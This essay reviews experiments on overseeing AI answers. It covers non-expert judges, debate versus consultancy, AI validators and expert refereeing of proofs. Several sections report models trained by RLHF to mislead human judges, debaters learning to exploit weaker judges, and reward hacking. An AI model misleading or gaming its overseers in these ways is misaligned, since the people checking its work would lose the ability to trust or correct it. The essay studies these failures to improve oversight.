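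At the end of the semester, 108 students wrote reports for the next class. Nearly half discussed problems that have no set procedure and may have no solution, which Merritt and Lewandowski call ill-defined. The students' most common advice was to persevere. One warned that hiding mistakes would prevent anyone from analysing the data properly. Another wrote that "there is no such thing as failing in research". That may be comforting, but it doesn't help anyone work out whether an unexpected result is a discovery or comes from a broken cell.

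The reports are weak evidence of how well students dealt with the failures. The students wrote them for a course assignment that asked for advice, so they had reason to sound positive. The study also didn't test whether the students' measurements were correct. All the teams started from the same code templates, so a mistake in a template could have affected every result.

The staff noticed the manufacturing defect because it killed the cells. If it had only made the cells wear out a little faster, all the teams could have measured the same misleading rate of decline, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Somebody would have had to test cells from another batch to discover the problem.

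## Experiments with non-expert judges of AI answers

The staff of a research course can't count how many wrong results they accept, because nobody can tell them which results are wrong. AI oversight researchers avoid this problem with designs like sandwiching, in which non-experts judge answers with AI help and the researchers then check those judgments against a hidden answer key.

A judge's score is hard to interpret unless we know how often the AI was right. If the AI answers three quarters of the questions correctly, a judge who always believes it scores 75%. In most experiments on consultancy, the researchers tell the AI which answer to defend and choose a wrong answer half the time, so the same judge would score 50%.

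Bowman and colleagues let their AI give its own answers in their 2022 sandwiching experiment. Participants answered 100 exam questions or 100 questions about short stories, first with a chat assistant and then, on different questions, without it.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 66% | 67% |
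| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone. On the stories, they could check some of the model's claims by asking for a quotation and searching the text for it. On the exam questions, they had no outside source, so they looked for inconsistencies in the model's answers, for instance by asking whether each option was true or false in a separate conversation.

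They were also overconfident. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on stories.

### Overseeing the model or deferring to it

*Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), reanalyses the transcripts of that experiment and offers a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best on questions where they sent none. They may have answered the questions they knew and copied the assistant's answers to the rest.

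The link between long conversations and wrong answers is weak evidence for this, because people probably ask more about hard questions. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy would have been enough. Each exam question had four options, so people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 57%, as the participants did without help. If they copied the model instead of guessing, and it was right 57% of the time, they would score about 75%, as the participants did with the model. The model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard, so skilful questioning may still have helped.

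The strategy can't explain the results on the stories, which nobody had time to read. It would also be useless on an open problem, where the judge knows none of the answers and would copy the AI every time.

In the longer 2025 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment designed to make prior knowledge less useful. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two options, and people scored 55% without help. They could then question GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model which answered three of the four questions correctly when asked directly. After about seven minutes on each question, people scored 71%, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers.

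Participants did catch some of the model's mistakes, answering correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where its direct answer was wrong. But they scored 71% overall, so they must also have answered wrongly in about 100 of the 576 cases where its direct answer was right. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't expose a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

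Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each option. They scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. The researchers found no significant overall benefit from reading the arguments, but participants who read them did better on the questions the model got wrong.

A second experiment gave judges much more time and let them check the answers independently. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on the same subjects. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, a stronger model that was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 also wrote a list of things to look up, which half of the freelancers received.

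After up to 16 hours of research each, the freelancers scored 74% without the list and 73% with it. Experts had confirmed that whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one item on the list was likely to point a non-expert in the right direction. Some checks should have been easy, such as looking up which of two Lojban words means "weep" and which means "scream". Yet both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

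Students in the pendulum labs similarly adjusted their data to fit the formula they expected to confirm. The freelancers knew that the AI was usually right, so they had good reason to expect their research to support its answer. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusion to the simple methods they tried, which didn't include multi-turn debate.

### Adding an opponent

In early experiments on debate, judges answered questions about a long text they hadn't read. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew the text to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help the judges. A follow-up the same year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still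 did about as well without the arguments as with them.

The first clear success came from longer debates. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had debaters argue about a story that they could read but the judge could not, except for short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, and 74% of the time after consultancies, in which one person argued without an opponent. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the mistakes in those consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote the missing passage.

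In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the design with AI debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. Judges also did better when the researchers chose more persuasive debaters, which suggests that in this setting the side with the right answer gained more from persuasive skill.

Much of this success probably came from finding evidence. The debaters had the story, which contained the answer, and could quote passages that the judge could trust. When judges can read the text themselves, the advantage of debate shrinks. On an open problem, no debater has a text that contains the answer, so an opponent can only point out a flaw in the reasoning and hope that the judge recognises it.

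Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this more directly in 2024, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic. When the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently do better than having the judge answer alone. But when an AI could choose which answer to defend and chose the wrong one, judges did better if another AI argued against it.

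In the original debate proposal of 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on images. The judge was a program that tried to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time with randomly chosen pixels and 89% of the time when two debaters, who could see the whole image, took turns choosing them. The debaters could select misleading pixels but couldn't fake any, so the evidence was always real.

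A 2026 experiment, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, compares debate with consultancy in this kind of game and recommends letting both debaters propose the same answer. That would suit open problems, where two honest systems may well agree. But a debater who commits to the opponent's answer at the start reveals evidence that does not help the judge. The proposed remedy is for that debater to name an answer only after all the evidence has been revealed, but this still needs testing in more realistic debates.

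### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of those stories had no reason to care which answer was right. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject people had strong views on. They recruited 68 of 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged claims, for example that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical ones.

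The answer key came from experts who had checked each claim against journal articles. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o had reference sources and argued for the sides the researchers assigned them. Judges could question the AI systems for three rounds but had to rely largely on the evidence the systems cited.

| | Before | After debate | Before | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
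| Mainstream beliefs | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |

The average for consultancy combines two large effects that nearly cancel out. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. The consultant moved accuracy about as far in either direction, so the judges were mostly following its advice.

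Judges with mainstream beliefs abandoned a right answer in 9% of debates, which had two advisers, compared with 23% of consultancies. Sceptics also did better with debate, but only by 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The conference version of the paper adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage for debate of between 4 and 10 points.

Judges remained overconfident after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.34 after consultancies and 0.23 after debates, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always claiming to be 50% sure.

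*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with less familiar subjects, including the history of supersonic airliners and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The researchers wrote a true and a false statement for each of 100 questions, and two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements in three short turns. Each person judged only one question, and about half started with a mistaken general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

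Judges who read a debate went from 41% correct to 58%, while those who questioned a single consultant went from 51% to 49%. The debate group's gain is statistically significant but easy to overrate, because the group started below chance. Random guessing would have raised its score to 50% on average. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and 92 people guessing at random would reach 58% about one time in eleven.

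Better evidence comes from adding a second group, who read a debate before discussing it with other judges. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%, and the two groups' combined final accuracy was 61%, which tossing a coin would very rarely produce. Debate probably helped these judges, though they still got about two in five questions wrong.

Discussion among the judges afterwards did not improve accuracy, but combining their separate votes did. Group accuracy rose from 43% to 63% with a simple majority vote, and from 46% to 65% with votes weighted by confidence. The judges' confidence was also informative, since those who were at least 75% sure after the debate were right 74% of the time.

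When AI models were the judges, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The stronger models were already right on most questions, so they had less room to improve than the human judges and more correct answers that a persuasive argument for the wrong side could change.

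### Checking a criticism or repeating it

In all these debates, the researchers told one side to defend an answer that the researchers knew was wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) dropped that rule in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. Another copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right.

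The AI in this experiment has to work out the answer rather than being given it, and the strong models did so on between 60% and 74% of the problems. In that respect the experiment is closer to an open problem than the others are. But the judge could inspect everything relevant to the problems, which were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles. The judge could trace a program on an example, or try a proposed rule for a puzzle on the sample grids. The researchers used hidden tests and solutions as the answer key.

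Each judge's score depended on recognising both right and wrong solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by accepting everything. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, if the critic says a program fails on an empty list, the judge can trace what the program does with that input. The judge could instead treat the objection as testimony and decide which of the two disagreeing speakers to believe.

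Elasky and colleagues looked for this difference in the judges' written reasoning. In the three pairs where the critic helped, judges who reached the right verdict had nearly always worked through the problem themselves. In a pair of OpenAI's open models, they did so in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one, so the criticism seems to have replaced the judge's own checking.

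With only five pairs, the experiment can't show which of the two conditions matters more, because both held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models, so general ability may explain some of the difference.

Judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's first response did as well as judges who saw the full exchange. In the successful pairs, their scores were also within three points of the critic's, so these judges were only about as reliable as their critic.

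A commenter on the researchers' online post about this work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, objected that it tested an assisted grader, not adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that their version wasn't adversarial. That makes the result more useful for everyday checking, where the AI is trying to be right, and less useful for overseeing a system that is trying to deceive.

### When training rewards persuasion

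Companies train AI systems partly on human approval, so an AI that learns to win over its judges could become harder to oversee. Even without such training, consultants who argue better can make judges less accurate. Michael and colleagues found evidence that more skilled debaters raised judges' accuracy in debates but lowered it in consultancies. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

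In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, affects people's ability to judge the model's answers. They trained models this way on questions about long texts and on programming tasks, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks.

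The researchers hadn't asked the models to mislead anyone. Training rewarded approval, which was easier to get than correct answers. The researchers could detect the problem because they had the right answers. A company that trained a model on people's judgments of its answers to open problems would see approval rise and might reasonably conclude that the model was improving.

Debate might reduce this danger by giving a second model a reason to expose misleading answers. Kenton and colleagues tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well, and RLAIF is a version of the training in which an AI gives the feedback. The researchers compared judges who saw only Alice's answer, judges who also saw Bob's criticism, and judges who saw both of these and Alice's reply.

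They also weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems alone. With each extra turn, the weakened judge's verdicts stayed closer to the truth during training, and Alice's answers became more accurate. With a normal judge, Alice's reply made no difference. But after a single round of criticism, the weakened judge's verdicts were still much less reliable than the normal judge's, so debate only partly made up for the judge's lack of ability.

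Other work is less reassuring. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and others in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that debate rewards persuasion, which may not coincide with truth, and propose that AI systems work together to resolve their disagreements. But removing the incentive to win also removes the incentive to look for the other side's mistakes.

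### Judges that share the AI's mistakes

A critic or judge can only catch a mistake that it doesn't make itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how often pairs of models made the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. More capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes.

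Copies of one model can share errors, as the two fruit-fly students share half of theirs, and a company can run a thousand copies.

In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was another copy of the model that had proposed the solution, and most of its mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions. Errors shared by the two copies would produce this pattern, but so would a general tendency to agree.

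Carro and colleagues provide more direct evidence on how copies influence one another. They put AI judges in panels of three or seven, instructed some to hold a true belief about the subject and others a false one, and let them discuss a debate they had read. In three-judge panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge who alone had the wrong answer.

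The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models from different companies, where 19% gave up the right answer and 26% gave up the wrong one. The difference between mixed panels and panels of copies was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of panels of copies fell from 51% to 48%.

An overseer therefore has some reason to consult different models, and to collect each model's verdict before it sees the others'. But the researchers planted the false beliefs themselves, and also gave the judges in mixed panels different personalities. If Goel and colleagues are right that the best models increasingly make the same mistakes, choosing models from different companies may help less over time.

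### Relying on a judge where no key exists

Somebody had the right answer in each of these experiments, but the judges and the AI systems had very different things to work with.

| Experiment | Answer key | What the judge could check | What the AI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | stored test answers | the story; on exams, only the AI's consistency | many of the answers |
| Michael and colleagues | stored test answers | quotations from a hidden story | the whole story |
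| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | experts' answers | anything online | the answer to 75% of questions |
| Rahman and colleagues | fact-checkers' verdicts | evidence the AI cited | reference sources |
| Carro and colleagues | researchers' own statements | the arguments | probably most of the answers |
| Elasky and colleagues | hidden tests and solutions | the program or puzzle itself | only what it could work out |

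In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the debaters were people who had read the story, as the AI debaters had.

Bowman and colleagues used the answer key to score participants and also to show them the right answer after each question, so that they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. This feedback probably didn't inflate the scores much, because accuracy rose by less than one percentage point between the first and second halves of the task. But as the researchers acknowledge, an overseer who is genuinely uncertain gets no such feedback and has to decide alone when a method is reliable enough to use.

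Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether a critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims. Comparing the critic with the judge requires solutions that somebody has already marked, and a critic that does well on those may not do well on open problems. Finding out whether the judge checks claims only requires reading the judge's reasoning. The researchers hope that critics can also expose hidden assumptions in scientific proposals or flaws in experiments, but they haven't tested this.

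Even a stored answer key can be wrong. While running debates on another set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues noticed that some arguments exposed mismatches between the instructions and the tests used to mark solutions, and they built a corrected set. On a mismatched task, a judge who correctly sided with the better argument could have been marked wrong.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained AI debaters to argue about stories hidden from the judges. Judges were right 83% of the time on the easier questions and 66% on the harder ones. On the harder questions, judges who heard a single consultant instead of a debate scored 57%, so the advantage of having an opponent may well extend to harder problems. But the accuracy doesn't carry over unchanged, and an overseer who used the 83% figure to decide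 how far to trust a verdict on an open problem could not find out how much too high it was.

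## Tests of AI on questions nobody had answered

One way around this difficulty is to give AI systems questions that nobody has answered yet, and have people check the answers afterwards. *UQ* (Nie, Liu et al., 2025) did this with 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. One question asks for the largest possible volume of a polyhedron whose edges have a total length of 1. Others describe part of the plot of a science fiction book and ask for its title.

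The researchers started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites. They kept those that were at least two years old, had no answers at all, and had enough views and votes for their site, which left 33,916. One AI model then attempted each question, and another judged the question and the attempt. Questions stayed in if they were clear, had an objective answer and seemed hard, which left 7,685. Human reviewers chose 500 of these.

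Some unanswered questions are not open problems, because someone already knows the answer. For example, if a person asks for the title of a novel they half remember, other readers of the novel know it. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have gone unanswered because few people paid attention to them. They used votes and views as a sign that people had tried to answer a question, but people can view a question without working on it.

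### Screening answers without a key

Experts had no time to check every answer, so the researchers built validators, which are programs or models that screen candidate answers without an answer key. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that a validator passes, and a false rejection is a right answer that it rejects.

Their main validator puts each answer through three checks. First, a model guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question, which exposes off-topic answers. It then looks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. The validator repeats each check three times and rejects the answer after a single failure.

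The researchers measured how often validators were wrong by testing them on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with known answers. AI models supplied one answer to each question, and the published percentages imply that 65 were right. The validator whose approvals were most often correct required two different models to agree. It passed 40 answers, of which 16 were right, and rejected the other 49 right answers.

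This validator's verdicts were correct 85% of the time, but rejecting all 500 answers would have been correct 87% of the time. Agreement with people can also be misleading. In a smaller test on the unanswered questions, human reviewers and a validator agreed about every answer from three of the four models, but only because both rejected all of them.

Making a validator stricter didn't reliably help. When the researchers extended one validator from three rounds to five, the share of right answers among those it passed fell from 31% to 26%, and it passed fewer of the right answers. Simpler validators tended to overrate answers from their own model or other models from the same company. The three-round version largely removed this bias. But four of the five models tested ranked first under at least one validator, so Nie and colleagues rank models only by the answers that people confirm.

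### Ten confirmed answers

In the 2025 results, OpenAI's o3-pro did best, with 75 of its 500 answers passing the validator. Across all models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. Experts, including some of the people who had asked the questions, checked 91 of these and confirmed answers to ten, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validator missed because it couldn't search the web.

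Of the 91 answers that people had finished checking, 10 (11%) were correct. The true share could be higher, because showing that an answer is wrong is easier than showing that it is right. The answers people had finished checking were therefore more likely to be wrong than the rest.

The project's website still listed ten solved questions in June 2026. According to UQ, 88 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed the validator, more than from any other model, but people had confirmed none of them, perhaps only because few had checked. All nine models on the list date from 2025, so the scores are very weak evidence about current systems. They do show that confirmation can be slow when it depends on volunteers.

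### When right answers are rare

Even a good validator passes mostly wrong answers if right ones are rare enough. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 candidate answers, of which 20 are right, and a validator passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It passes 19 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so about one in six of the answers that reach a person is right.

The same validator would look excellent on an exam where half the answers were right.

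| Right answers among 1,000 | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Share of passed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| 20 | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 100 | 2% |

An overseer can measure both of a validator's error rates correctly on solved problems and still be badly wrong about how far to trust an answer the validator passes, because that also depends on what share of the candidate answers are right. Nobody knows that share for a set of open problems.

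The validator is still useful. Without it, a person would have to read 50 answers to find each right one, and with it they read about six. In general, let *p* be the share of candidates that are right, *a* the rate of false acceptance and *r* the rate of false rejection. The number of answers a person reads for each right one is then

1 + (1 − *p*)*a* / (*p*(1 − *r*)).

When *p* is small, reducing *a* helps far more than reducing *r*. Passing only 1% of wrong answers instead of 10% would raise the share of right answers among those reaching a person from 16% to two thirds. Passing every right answer instead of 95% of them would raise it only to 17%. But a false rejection may throw away the only solution anyone has found, so an overseer can't simply make the validator as strict as possible.

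### Rejecting wrong answers without losing right ones

The formula comes from *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026), whose first author also co-led the UQ project. In one-sided verification, the overseer first decides what share of right answers they are willing to reject by mistake, say 5%, and then rejects as many wrong answers as possible within that limit.

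The usual way to check a solution is to ask a model many times whether it is right, and reject it if enough of the replies are negative. More replies give a better estimate of how often the model would accept the solution, but they don't make the model more accurate. In the researchers' tests, the gains from extra replies levelled off within the first few dozen.

Their own method, OSVerify, separates finding errors from judging them. A model first checks the whole solution, then each half, then each quarter, and lists specific errors that might invalidate it. It always has the full solution in view, so it doesn't object to a step merely because the justification is in another part. Many of the listed errors are false alarms, so the model then judges each one separately, deciding whether it is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the solution. The model answers 16 times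 for each error. If the share of answers calling any one error serious reaches a set threshold, OSVerify rejects the solution.

Judging a specific objection is easier than searching a long proof for errors. On research-level problems, a model gave a bad case a worse score than a good one 68% of the time when judging whole solutions and 90% of the time when judging proposed errors. The judges in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues also did better when they had a critic's objection and checked it themselves.

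The researchers tested the method on problems with known solutions, which they hid from the models. They chose fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. This table gives the share of wrong solutions that one of these models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of the right ones.

| Problems | Voting on whole solutions | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained second step |
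|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition level) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof (research level) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On average across the tests, the method cut the number of wrong solutions a person would have to read by 46% compared with voting, or by 57% with training.

The results depend on how many right solutions the overseer is willing to reject by mistake. On the research problems, the untrained version rejected 50% of wrong solutions when it could reject no right ones, and 61% when it could reject a tenth of the right ones. On the Putnam problems, the untrained version couldn't reject any wrong solutions without also rejecting right ones, while the trained version rejected 86% of wrong solutions.

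With training, the Putnam result is very close to that of the validator in the example above, which passed 10% of wrong answers. The research result is much weaker. If only 20 of 1,000 research solutions were right, the trained version would pass 19 of them along with about 370 wrong ones, so a person would still have to read about 20 solutions to find each right one. With voting, they would have to read about 34. A stronger model would probably do better, but the gap between the Putnam and research results is a reason not to apply competition results to open problems.

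The figures are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each rejection threshold using the same solutions they reported results on. Someone working on open problems would have to set the threshold beforehand on solved problems, and couldn't be sure that it would still reject only 5% of right answers. The method also can't reject a solution unless the first step proposes the error that matters. On Hard2Verify, training the second step didn't improve the results because the first step was already the bottleneck.

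### Errors in research papers

Nie and colleagues then used stronger models to review 11 preprints from OpenAI, each presented as solving a central problem in some area of mathematics. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed. It also found mistakes in papers that leading journals had published or were considering, and their authors revised them.

The experts only had to see that a step failed, as Braun did when he rejected a reader's proof of the Collatz conjecture. But the researchers don't say how many false alarms the experts had to read, so we can't tell how much time the reviews saved.

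The main conclusions of all 11 preprints still held after revision. An overseer who discarded every paper with a serious error would have lost 11 correct results. In research, sending a rejected proof back for repair is often better than discarding it. A false alarm then does less harm, but somebody has to check the proof again.

The researchers also paired OSVerify with an AI system that solves mathematical problems and applied it to relative Langlands duality, a set of conjectures connecting integrals of highly symmetric functions with special values of L-functions, which encode information about numbers. The system proved three previously open statements. The first is that multiplication in a certain algebra gives the same result in either order. The second is that a related algebra is "flat", meaning roughly that it varies without sudden jumps as a parameter changes. The third removes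 extra assumptions from a relation that mathematicians had proved only in special cases.

OSVerify gave the solver feedback as it worked and accepted the final proofs. Human experts read the proofs and confirmed them, but nobody used a formal proof checker. This is good evidence that the combined system can produce correct new mathematics. It is weaker evidence for OSVerify itself, because the researchers don't report what the solver would have done without it. The researchers also had more expertise than most overseers would. One of them, Shurui Liu, had co-written the paper that posed the third conjecture.

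OSVerify found a mistake in an earlier version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed it. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it suggests that searching a proof piece by piece can find errors that repeated ordinary reviews miss.

### When the labels are opinions

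*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge AI safety research proposals. Nobody can settle whether a research project is worth doing by reading the proposal, the way a mathematician can eventually settle whether a proof is right by reading it, so the only available labels were the opinions of other researchers.

The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. One prompt was about what research would help when a system does well on security tests but still fails against new kinds of attack. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

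The models had to choose which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. All the other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at the time on general tests of AI agents.

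The test has only 92 pairs, so a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the best would have reached about 60% in roughly four out of ten such tests. Luck is a less convincing explanation for Fable 5's score rising from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. A test this small could easily miss modest differences between the other models.

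Fable 5 also did much better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, Fable 5 was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues found a likely reason for this gap, which is that when both proposals answered the same prompt, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

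The 77% for people also needs careful interpretation, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which people were likely to agree. Overall, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised agreement further.

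In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was long enough for people or models to form a considered opinion.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the experts were right, because nobody had carried out the projects. Each label records what one researcher preferred. A model that disagreed might have poor judgement, or might have correctly rated the less popular project as more likely to work, and the test would mark it wrong either way. A model trained to score well on these labels would also learn any mistakes the researchers share.

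### Waiting for later evidence

An AI's answers to open questions can sometimes be checked against later research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The test covered four fields and more than 90,000 proposals. The models proposed many of the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

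Publication is in one respect a better test than a ten-minute opinion, because researchers had to commit months of work to the ideas they published. But it measures only which ideas they chose to pursue, so an excellent proposal that nobody pursued would get a low score. Experts who compared the proposals with real papers, without knowing which were which, gave the lowest ratings to proposals that no paper resembled. Most of these were therefore probably weak ideas rather than missed opportunities, but this conclusion again relies on opinion. Testing it would require carrying out some of the proposals that nobody pursued.

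The same problem affects answers that a validator has rejected. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the validator rejects 883 answers, only one of which is right. A person who checked 100 of the rejected answers at random would miss it 89% of the time. In the UQ project, people set out to check only the answers that had passed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a three-round validator using OpenAI's o3 had rejected about two thirds of the right answers. If it rejected the same share on the unanswered questions, then besides the ten confirmed answers there would be about twenty more right answers that nobody had read. Those might be found only if somebody else solved the same problems and compared the answers.

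## How AI answers to open mathematical problems were checked

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from Thomas Bloom's online list of Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers. Weil deleted the announcement.

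A referee who checked only the mathematics would not have caught this, because the mistake was about who had found the answers.

A couple of months later, Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into the same difficulty, and others. They had a system built on the company's Gemini model attempt the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open, and an AI validator rejected most of the attempts. Mathematicians graded 200 of the remaining answers.

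| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but beside the point | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the question Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |

An answer is correct but beside the point if it validly proves something Erdős didn't mean to ask, for instance because the wording on the site allows a trivial reading. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) describes five of the 13 good answers as seemingly new and the other eight as already in the literature, so the experts graded 40 answers for each one that looked new. The five are only "seemingly" new because a search can miss an earlier solution.

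### Refereeing proofs that somebody already had

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems that research mathematicians had solved. The mathematicians hadn't published their solutions, which helped keep the answers out of the literature. Each problem had a proof of at most eight pages. The systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three that university teams had built on public models. One system failed to produce a solution to one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions to grade.

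In June 2026, thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. At least two of them read each solution, and it passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When a referee couldn't decide how serious a gap was, the editors counted it as minor if a mathematician in the field could be trusted to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

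At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The best attempts at two others needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

The contributors' proofs were of limited use as an answer key. Several problems stated a result as true and asked for a proof, so the referees had to read the whole argument. On a problem about random heat flow, one system found a correct proof that used a different approach from the human one and impressed the referees. Another problem asked for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality holds. Its contributors had proved the inequality only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, though they suspect that it holds up to 1/3, so part of the problem was open to them too.

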